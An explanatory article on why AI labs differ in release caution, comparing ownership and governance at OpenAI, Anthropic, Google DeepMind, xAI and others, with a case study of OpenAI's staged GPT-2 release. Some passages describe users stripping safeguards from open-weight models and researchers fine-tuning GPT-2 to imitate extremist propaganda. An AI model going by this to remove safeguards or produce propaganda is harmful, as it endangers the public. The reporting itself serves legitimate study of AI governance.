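# Release caution at AI labs with different ownership and governance

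## How AI models are released and who controls the labs

Release caution is the practice of delaying, narrowing or withholding the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model because of the harm it might do. AI labs, the companies and institutes that train large models, differ widely in how cautious they are. Some release a new model to the public within weeks of finishing it, while others keep it in-house for months or give it only to a few partners. Some also publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that produce its behaviour, which lets anyone with enough computing power run a copy.

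The labs also differ in ownership. A nonprofit controls one of them, a founder with extra votes controls another, and a third answers to ordinary shareholders. Whether this explains the differences in how they release models is disputed. Other proposed explanations are a lab's competitive position (whether it leads, trails or has an existing business to defend), its founders' beliefs about AI, and how dangerous the particular model is.

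Four labs handled their early models differently. In February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, announced the text-generating model GPT-2 and held back its largest version for nine months out of concern about misuse. Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021, finished training a first version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 and did not release it that year. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and in July it published those of Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. Each lab had a different kind of owner, but the labs also had different rivals, leaders and models, so ownership may not explain the contrast.

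### From internal use to open weights

A lab can choose how openly to release a model. The more open the release, the less the lab can monitor the model, change it or take it back.

During internal use, only the lab's staff can run the model. The lab knows every user, can record everything they do, and can retrain the model or switch it off without breaking a promise to any customer. Some models never leave this stage. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind, then Google's sister company, kept completely private.

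In a restricted release, the lab gives only selected partners or vetted users access to the model. It can bind them by contract and cut off one without affecting the others. The model usually still runs on servers the lab controls, so the lab can log requests and replace a faulty version with a corrected one. However, the lab has little control over what partners do with the model's answers.

General release makes the model available to any customer through an app or an application programming interface (API), a paid connection over which a customer's own software sends requests to the model. The weights stay with the lab, and every request passes through its systems, so the lab can filter requests and answers, close the accounts of people who break its rules, replace the model with a new version for everyone at once, or withdraw it. Seger and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's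 Claude 2 were available this way in 2023. Monitoring is harder at this scale, because a lab cannot know most of its customers and a person can split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Withdrawal is also more disruptive once people depend on the model. Kembery and Reed (2024) warn in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* that removing access can be difficult and can hurt the users who lose it.

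Some labs also sell fine-tuning, which is further training of the model on a customer's data. The lab still holds the weights and can inspect both the data and the resulting model. But fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards the lab trained into the model, so a lab that offers it has more to check than one that only answers requests.

When a lab releases a model with open weights, it publishes the trained parameters for download and cannot reverse the decision. Seger and colleagues describe the control it loses. Users can remove the safeguards, and in 2023 nobody had a reliable way to prevent this. Users with enough skill and computing power can also fine-tune the model, without oversight, to do dangerous things it could not do before. If a serious flaw comes to light, the lab can publish a repaired version but cannot make anyone install it, and people who exploit the flaw have an incentive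 not to. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the lab will often be unable to find out that someone has broken it. Safety tests run before publication are also less useful, because they cover only the original model and people may be using a modified version a month later.

Releasing open weights is not always reckless. Seger and colleagues grant that openness lets outsiders examine a model, speeds up useful research and spreads control over the technology among more people. They concluded only that the risks might outweigh these benefits for some highly capable models they expected in the near future. Kembery and Reed point out that excessive restriction stops outsiders from doing safety research that requires access, leaves useful applications unbuilt, and concentrates decisions about AI in few hands.

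A lab can move along the range over time. In a staged release, it releases a model in steps, by size or by group of users, with time between steps to look for harm. Where evidence is unclear, Kembery and Reed recommend a similar approach, in which the lab runs a long trial in a closely monitored API and studies how a group of users behaves before making any permanent decision.

### Timing, audience and weights

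People who call a lab cautious may mean that it released a model late, that it let few people use it, or that it kept the weights to itself. These are separate decisions. Kembery and Reed distinguish the last two with a grid. Its rows are groups of users: governments and their AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, and the public. Its columns are kinds of access, from a chat window through an ordinary API and a fine-tuning API to downloadable weights. A lab can give each group a different kind of access to the same model. In the same week, it might give the weights to a government institute, fine-tuning access to trusted researchers, and a chat window to the public. The grid leaves out when each group gets access, which the lab also has to decide.

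A lab can be strict about one aspect of a release, such as its timing, and lax about another, such as access to the weights. OpenAI took nine months to release the full GPT-2 model, but it then published the weights, which is the most permissive form of release. Google released Bard quickly and to the general public but kept the weights. Meta let a restricted audience download the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy online. A limit on who may have a model is hard to enforce once the files have left the lab's servers.

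A ranking of labs from most to least cautious therefore depends on which decision is being compared. The same factor may also explain one decision but not another. For example, pressure from a rival could easily lead a lab to launch a model sooner without giving it any reason to publish the model's weights.

A lab's motives are also hard to separate. Release caution covers only what a lab does because of possible harm, but keeping weights secret also protects its product from competitors. Seger and colleagues attribute the move towards restricted access in 2023 to both competitive concerns and worries about misuse. A lab may also launch late because its product is unfinished or it is short of computing power. Kembery and Reed add that the kind of access that attracts the most paying customers may also help malicious users most, so commercial motives can discourage caution as well as produce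 decisions that look cautious.

Outsiders can see when a model was released and to whom, but seldom why. Kembery and Reed found that labs' decisions about access in 2024 were often ad hoc and opaque. Their example is OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, which mentioned limiting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. A lab's own account of its reasons is evidence, but it comes from an interested party, so a published rule written before the lab had a particular model to sell deserves more weight than an explanation offered afterwards.

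### Forms of ownership

A lab's legal form is the kind of entity it is. Its governance covers who appoints the board and who can approve or stop a decision. The two overlap, and one company can combine several of the forms below.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not distribute any profits it earns. Its board must serve a stated mission under the supervision of public officials. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It reorganised in October 2025 after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to *Built to benefit everyone*, a statement by the chair of its board (Taylor, 2025).

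A nonprofit can also own part of a business, which gives it a financial interest to weigh alongside its mission. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that now controls OpenAI's commercial arm, started 2025 with about $14 million on hand. By the end of that year, its holding in the company was worth about $167 billion, including rights to further shares, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That holding makes up nearly all of the foundation's wealth.

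A capped-profit company pays its investors up to a fixed multiple of what they put in and passes anything beyond that to a nonprofit. OpenAI created a subsidiary of this kind in 2019, with a cap of 100 times the investment for the earliest backers. The 2025 reorganisation removed the cap. All holders now own conventional stock that rises in value with the company, according to OpenAI's page *Our structure*.

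A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public, Anthropic's directors must weigh the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's declared purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty leaves the directors considerable discretion and does not require them to delay any given model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* rated Anthropic's PBC status "a bigger deal" than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and said it might lead some investors to value the shares lower. The comparison is odd because OpenAI's commercial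 arm is also a PBC, and the foundation appoints its whole board.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, meaning it exists to pursue a stated aim rather than to look after property for named people, as an ordinary trust does. Its trustees have no share in the profits, and they hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a majority of the company's directors.

An ordinary listed company sells shares on a stock exchange, usually with one vote each, and the shareholders elect the board. It must publish its accounts and describe the risks to its business. A privately held company can keep much of this information to itself. Cousins (2026), in *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, reports that Deutsche Bank considers the disclosures of private AI developers limited and expects stock market listings to reveal their business models. This matters for research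 on governance because a listed lab must describe its voting arrangements in a public filing, while a private lab's arrangements may be known only from what it chooses to disclose.

In a dual-class company, some shares carry more votes than others, and founders usually hold the ones with more votes. SpaceX, the rocket company that now owns Elon Musk's AI lab xAI, gives ten votes to each Class B share and one to each Class A share, the kind it sells to the public. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ, reporting on the company's filing, observed that such structures limit public shareholders' power to influence strategy or challenge management. For example, if insiders own 10 of every 100 shares and each of theirs carries ten votes, they cast 100 votes against the public's 90, or about 53% of the total.

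A subsidiary's parent company owns it and chooses its board, and whoever controls the parent makes the final decisions about the subsidiary's models. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, is part of Google, whose parent is Alphabet. It has internal ethics reviews and published principles, but Cousins cites the view of the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland, a professional body, that commercial priorities ultimately control them.

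### The main labs in December 2026

OpenAI now consists of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and a PBC, OpenAI Group. When the reorganisation closed, the foundation owned 26% of the group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. These percentages are a poor guide to control, because OpenAI states that the foundation alone appoints all the group's directors and can replace them at any time. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, writes in its assessment, *November update*, that the foundation can also halt the release of a model. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that in June 2026 OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing but had not settled on a date.

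Anthropic's arrangement is the most complex. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, pointed out that only one of its five classes of common stock was for sale to the public. Under the terms that Anthropic filed in October 2026, buyers on the exchange get Class A shares with one vote each. Business partners mainly hold Class N shares, which normally have no vote, and employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which count only on certain limited matters. The trust's Class T stock elects the majority of the board. A single Class F share, owned by a company that the seven co-founders formed, carries 50.1% of the votes on everything that goes to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. That percentage is fixed, so new stock does not dilute it, whereas founders with ten-vote shares lose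 influence as they sell them or as the company issues new stock. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, reported that Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November.

SpaceX, a Texas corporation according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), acquired xAI before going public on 12 June. Musk held 85.1% of SpaceX's votes when the company filed in May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

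The table adds Microsoft, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, the French company Mistral, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research institute in Seattle. Company documents and reports from 2025 and 2026 support the entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The voting entries for the other seven labs are less certain because they describe arrangements that were common knowledge by 2025 rather than figures from current filings.

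| Lab | Legal form | Who holds the votes | Publicly traded? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | OpenAI Foundation appoints all directors | No |
| Anthropic | PBC with a purpose trust and five share classes | Trust elects most directors; founders' company has 50.1% of general votes | Yes, since November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, a company with several share classes | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold the largest block | Alphabet is |
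| Meta | Dual-class company | Founder Mark Zuckerberg has a majority | Yes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a dual-class company | Elon Musk, with 85.1% of SpaceX's votes before its listing | SpaceX is, since June 2026 |
| Microsoft | Ordinary listed company | Shareholders, with one vote per share | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Privately held company | Founder Liang Wenfeng | No |
| Alibaba | Listed company | Shareholders, but a partnership of senior managers nominates most directors | Yes |
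| Mistral | Privately held company | Founders and investors | No |
| Ai2 | Nonprofit | Its board; there are no shares | No |

The table shows no obvious link between ownership and openness. Meta (a dual-class company), DeepSeek and Mistral (private firms), Alibaba (a listed group) and Ai2 (a nonprofit) have all published the weights of important models. The ownership details in the table also do not all apply to earlier release decisions. OpenAI had a different legal form when it held back GPT-2, and neither Anthropic nor SpaceX had public shareholders before 2026, so public shareholders had no vote in what either company released or withheld before then.

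## The view that legal form and governance decide

The case that legal form and governance explain release caution rests on particular duties and powers, because a label such as "nonprofit" or "listed company" doesn't show who inside a lab can delay a release. In its strongest form, the view is that a lab is freer to delay a model if it owes its investors less than an ordinary company does, or if a body responsible for its mission can restrain the people who want to launch.

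The argument is that investors bear the lost sales from a delay, while harm from an early release falls mostly on other people. Giving modest weight to those people's losses can therefore reverse a decision to launch. In an invented example, waiting three months would cost a lab $500 million in profit and prevent an expected $2 billion of harm, of which the lab itself would pay $200 million through lawsuits and lost customers. Directors who count only the company's own losses will launch, because waiting saves the company less than it costs. If they give the other $1.8 billion of harm even a quarter of the weight they give to profit, the case for waiting grows by $450 million to $650 million, and they delay.

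A governing body with a mission can impose substantial costs on investors, as happened at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The company kept an independent board to protect its social mission after the consumer-goods group Unilever bought it. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in Israeli-occupied territory, and several US states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total in response, according to Fortune (2026). The law professor Jesse Fried, who thought the arrangement a mistake, told the magazine that the board's members could do whatever they wanted, however much they damaged Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them. The same independence could be an advantage for a lab that might need to withhold a profitable model.

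### What directors may consider

Directors need legal room to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) protects its directors from investor lawsuits over safety decisions that do not maximise shareholder value, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

However, being legally allowed to delay a release does not give directors a reason to do so. Anthropic conceded this in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, where it argued for a further safeguard. It wrote that PBC status permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides stockholders, or align their incentives with the public's.

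The duty also makes less difference between the labs than it might seem. American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors make in good faith, so the board of an ordinary company can usually delay a product too, by arguing that a harmful launch would damage the company's reputation and eventually hurt its shareholders. PBC status matters most when a delay is plainly bad for shareholders even in the long run, which a board would seldom admit.

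### Who appoints the board

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to make its directors accountable in a way that PBC status does not. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Four of the trust's five seats were occupied in October 2026. Lichtenberg lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

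The trust owns the single Class T share, which has no expiry date. According to *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), this share lets the trustees appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The founders choose the other three through their Class F share. On paper, the trust's appointees can therefore outvote the rest of the board.

In October 2026 the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust lacked a majority on the board because one of their four seats had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three others (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi). The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the company's charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. If the board had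 split along those lines over a launch, his side would have won. The charter that loops examined predates the stock market listing, but the vacancy shows that trustees who are slow to fill a seat can lose their majority.

Under the October prospectus, the board also has a check on the trust. One of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. If the trustees choose a new person for that seat, or remove its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and send the decision to an employee vote, as 凤凰网 reports. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee but exempts any "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust controls the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on KSL. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a founder, sits on the committee under this exemption.

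The founders and the trust can each be sure of choosing three directors, but the employees may decide a dispute over the seventh. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They can do so only if the nominating committee first refuses the trust's choice, but the trust's majority is still clearly less secure than "four of seven" suggests.

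The trustees also have to want to use their power. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped choose the first trustees, and Frazier thought this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Anthropic describes the trust in its prospectus as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees in October had made a career mainly in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Trustees without technical expertise must rely on the company's staff to tell them how dangerous a model is.

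The OpenAI Foundation has more power over appointments, because it does not share its right to choose and remove directors with founders or employees. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, so they largely oversee themselves. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that for people in both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two of the foundation's directors are more detached. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board's meetings as a non-voting observer.

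### Advance notice and the power to halt

An overseer who hears about a launch only afterwards can object but can't prevent it. Anthropic's charter required the company to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of its shares. loops presumes that the purpose was to let the trust act through its directors if it objected. The requirement may not cover an ordinary launch, because a general release leaves the weights on Anthropic's own servers and so doesn't obviously transfer anything.

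Accounts of whether the trust can stop a release conflict. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article from four days before the prospectus, went further, saying the trust could block important decisions. But according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The prospectus deserves the most weight, because a company can be sued for false statements in a document it uses to sell shares. The accounts are compatible if the trust can block decisions only through the directors it appoints.

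Those directors may not make the decision either. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the prospectus did not seem to explicitly require management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, both appointees of the trust. A trustee worried about a launch would have to persuade the trust's directors, who would then have to persuade the executives, and no published rule obliges the executives to comply.

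OpenAI's arrangement is more explicit. As part of its 2025 reorganisation, the company signed a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general that covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. According to Stokel-Walker, the committee can require changes to safety procedures, including halting a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

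OpenAI's management ordinarily decides on releases. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, an internal group of staff assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can veto that decision, but to do so it has to learn enough about the model in time.

### Protection from investors

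Directors who want to delay a release may give in if shareholders can replace them. Anthropic's founders planned their extra votes partly to prevent this. Before the filing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cited two people familiar with the plans, who said the votes would help insulate the founders from outside pressure. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect any stockholder vote or election of directors, "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, which hold Class N shares, have even less say.

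Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that any four of the seven founders control the Class F share, because a majority of them decides how it votes. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes follow the split among Class A holders, so a deadlock would give public shareholders influence. The share lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained members for 90 days. After that, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election at a time, which slows any attempt to replace the board.

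The founders' votes also do not depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the Class F vote. Founders who kept only a small stake would lose less money from a delay, although for now each owns about 240 million Class A shares.

A lab needs money no matter which class of shares elects its directors. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and a long delay to an important model would make it harder to find that money. The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem because its wealth depends on the company it oversees.

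Protection from investors lets the people with the votes follow their own judgement, but it doesn't make them cautious. They may want to move faster than shareholders would like. The Class F share helps Anthropic wait only if the founders already want to, and in that case their beliefs at least partly explain the caution.

The founders' extra votes give Alphabet some protection from outside investors too, but its governance doesn't bind it to a mission. Alphabet is not a public benefit corporation, no outside trust or nonprofit elects its directors, and no agreement with an attorney general gives a safety committee the power to halt a Gemini release. Google DeepMind's internal reviewers work for the company whose products they review. If governance determines how cautious a lab is, Google should release an equally dangerous model sooner than OpenAI or Anthropic would in the same market.

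### Whether the powers are real

The most direct objection is that choosing directors is different from deciding launches. A lab may settle a release date in days, while trustees who disagree must first persuade their directors or find new ones. Removing a director over a single launch would also be drastic, and removing the designated director could trigger a vote of the whole staff. The objection is strong against Anthropic's trust but weaker against OpenAI's safety committee, which can act on a release directly.

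Another objection is that stockholders may be able to get rid of the trust. The lawyers who helped design it wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement, and that the required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. They called the trust "a kind of modest experiment". A later essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

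The charter that loops examined in October 2026 offers the trust more protection than this suggests. It gave stockholders no way to override the trust. The only relevant clause allowed the Class T share to become an ordinary share if both the trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock agreed. loops inferred that any means of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was not public at the time, and neither was a voting agreement that the trust appeared to have signed, which might limit its choice of directors.

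The stock market listing also changed who could plausibly assemble a supermajority. If the Class F share counts in such a vote, public shareholders cannot reach one without the founders, who hold 50.1%, and the founders cannot reach one alone. The main threat to the trust would then be founders who had fallen out with the trustees and could win over enough other holders, rather than impatient investors. This may reassure people who trust the founders, but it weakens the claim that the trust is an independent check on them.

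OpenAI's history raises a broader doubt, because a board can use its legal power and still lose. On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days later, and most of the directors behind the dismissal left. Fortune says safety concerns reportedly played a part in the dismissal, while Stokel-Walker cites an independent review that blamed a breakdown in trust. The case is good evidence that staff and investors can defeat a board with full legal control, but because the motive is disputed, it is poor evidence about how a board would fare if it halted a particular release. Anthropic's employees now also have a formal vote in a dispute over the designated director.

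In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose a test for such claims. They ask a lab to name the person who owns each decision, give the date the arrangement took effect, and publish a number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge. They also ask for a power to stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has. They call a power to stop that has never been used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

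OpenAI passes part of this test. Its framework gives the release decision to the chief executive, and its committee's power dates from October 2025. But the committee is not publicly known to have halted a release under the memorandum, and there is no public count of how often it has changed one. Anthropic does worse, because its prospectus does not make clear who makes the final decision on a launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues found that no lab had yet described who outside the company could stop anything. OpenAI's committee hardly counts as outside the company, since it belongs to the foundation that controls it.

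### Influence before a vote

Defenders of these arrangements reply that trustees influence a company long before anyone votes. Trustees advise the company as well as choosing directors, and executives who expect an objection may change a launch plan before the trustees see it. A trust that worked well might therefore never need to remove a director. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They consider the number of decisions changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, and note that bank supervisors use their milder powers, such as questions and warnings, a thousand times for every use of the strongest.

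But they add that a warning influences its recipient only if the recipient believes an order could follow. Switzerland's financial regulator expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023. OpenAI's committee could give an order. Anthropic's trustees can only threaten to change the board, which is slower, so their advice depends more on the executives' goodwill. The reply is also hard to test, because a trust that settles every disagreement quietly looks the same from outside as one that nobody listens to.

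The best direct evidence of quiet influence by the trustees concerns Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic initially deemed too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The Financial Times reported that the trustees had encouraged Anthropic to limit the rollout. If so, a body with no financial stake in the company argued for caution in a major release decision without needing a vote.

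However, the report rests on a single anonymous source. Readers cannot judge how much that person saw or what they stood to gain, and anyone close to Anthropic or the trust had an interest in showing that the company's unusual oversight worked. Even if the account is accurate, the trustees may have encouraged the decision without causing it, because Anthropic's executives may already have planned a limited rollout. A launch plan that predated the trustees' advice and proposed a wider release than the one Anthropic chose would be stronger evidence of their influence.

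## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

People who think a lab's legal form affects its caution often cite OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. OpenAI was a nonprofit when it announced the model on 14 February 2019, and it withheld the full version although AI researchers usually published their models at the time. Over the next nine months it explained its reasoning in unusual detail, so outsiders can compare its reasons with its actions.

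GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 8 million web pages (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). The model could produce a page or more of coherent prose, but even on familiar subjects about half its attempts were poor, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI made four versions with different numbers of parameters. The larger versions wrote more coherently, which made them more useful to anyone who wanted to deceive people.

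| 2019 | Version of GPT-2 released | Change at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | None; still a nonprofit |
| March | None | Creates a capped-profit company |
| May | 355 million | None |
| July | None | Microsoft invests $1 billion |
| August | 774 million | None |
| November | 1.5 billion (the full model) | None |

OpenAI's early posts gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions, such as 117 million for the smallest.

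### Reasons and safeguards

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, flood social media with abuse, and automate spam and phishing. In February 2019 it withheld the weights of the larger versions, along with the training data and training code. It knew that some researchers could build a copy anyway, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models would mean. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

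In its February announcement, OpenAI gave no release schedule and promised only to discuss its strategy publicly in six months. It first described a staged release in May, and MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) treated this as a change of position. In November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), most of whom worked at OpenAI, presented staging as OpenAI's approach from the start. The dates matter because OpenAI was a nonprofit when it decided to withhold the model but had created a company with investors by the time it announced the stages.

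Between releases, OpenAI published samples of text from all four versions so that other researchers could build detectors. It also gave four research institutions access to the larger versions before the public had them. Under the standard agreement, a partner could use the model only for approved research, had to report to OpenAI every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

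### How convincing readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the nonprofit Politiwatch tested whether people believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave the model the opening of a New York Times article about North Korea and had it write the rest. For the first experiment, they picked the most readable results, as a propagandist might. The first stage had 125 people per version of the story, according to the methods appendix of *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020). In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real Times articles.

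A second experiment used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, and a program stripped out stray text such as advertisements. Two hundred people per version each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10, which averaged 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, although the full model produced slightly more stories with perfect ratings (19 of 200, against 14). Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

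OpenAI wrote that the small gain over the 774-million-parameter version made it more inclined to release the full model. This is reasonable if the only question is how much harm the last step adds, but a lab that compares each version only with the previous one can reach a dangerous model through small steps, none of which looks alarming. The comparison with the 355-million-parameter version, whose output readers found clearly less credible, better shows how much the releases after May added.

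Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020), in *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, found that people largely could not tell machine-written news from human writing, but that reading it did little to change their policy views. That result would have supported a faster release, but the paper appeared ten months after OpenAI published the full model. The research was also not wholly independent. Kreps and colleagues disclosed that OpenAI had provided early access under a non-disclosure agreement and employed Miles Brundage, the third author.

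### Detection and extremist propaganda

OpenAI's researchers tested whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. They gave detectors an equal mix of human and machine text, so guessing would be right half the time. A simple detector based on word frequencies was right 88% of the time for the smallest version but 74% for the largest. Detection was easier when the researchers limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely options for each word, which makes its prose more predictable. For the final release, Solaiman and colleagues adapted RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text, and reached about 95% accuracy on the largest version's output.

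The detector's 95% accuracy is too low for a website to rely on. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 100 of every 10,000 posts on a forum and the detector judged 95% of both kinds correctly. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 human ones, so about five of every six flagged posts would be human-written. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. It published the 95% detector anyway to help researchers, while acknowledging that people could use it to practise evading detection.

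Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism (CTEC) studied a more specific danger by fine-tuning four copies of GPT-2, one each on white-supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts they had collected. They asked each copy to complete a sentence about the greatest danger facing the world, then fed the last sentence of its answer back in three times to get a longer passage. They generated about 50 such passages per copy, counted the most distinctive words, and used a program to group the passages by topic.

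The passages mostly matched the ideology of the training texts, but the white-supremacist copy produced several lines attacking Christianity before returning to its usual targets, possibly because one manifesto in its training data quoted such arguments to rebut them. CTEC also found that Grover, a detector from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington, missed most text from the fine-tuned copies. However, it almost never flagged human writing, so a few flags on one account could still justify suspicion. The study shows that extremists could have used GPT-2 to produce propaganda in bulk, but the centre had not yet tested whether that propaganda would persuade readers.

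OpenAI also watched public forums with a history of organising disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people with little technical skill discussing misuse, but no code and no actual attacks. Solaiman and colleagues believed press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, so publicity about the danger may have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about. They knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2, but could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. Their findings are therefore decent evidence that amateurs were not misusing GPT-2, but only weak evidence that more capable groups were not.

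In August, OpenAI wrote that findings from a partner, or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan to release the full model. CTEC later showed that GPT-2 could imitate extremists, and OpenAI released the full model the month after that finding. OpenAI may have weighed the finding and judged the risk acceptable, but no published result is known to have delayed any stage of the release.

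### Outside copies and the final release

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs that month, partly to show that it was possible. Neither had a background in language modelling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. The computing cost them about $50,000, according to the encyclopedia article *GPT 2*.

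Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because such models were the best available tools for recognising their own output. OpenAI's detection results cast some doubt on this, since Solaiman and colleagues got better accuracy by adapting RoBERTa than by adapting a GPT-2 model of the same size. But they trained their detector on GPT-2's output, so defenders still needed samples, which OpenAI had published in May.

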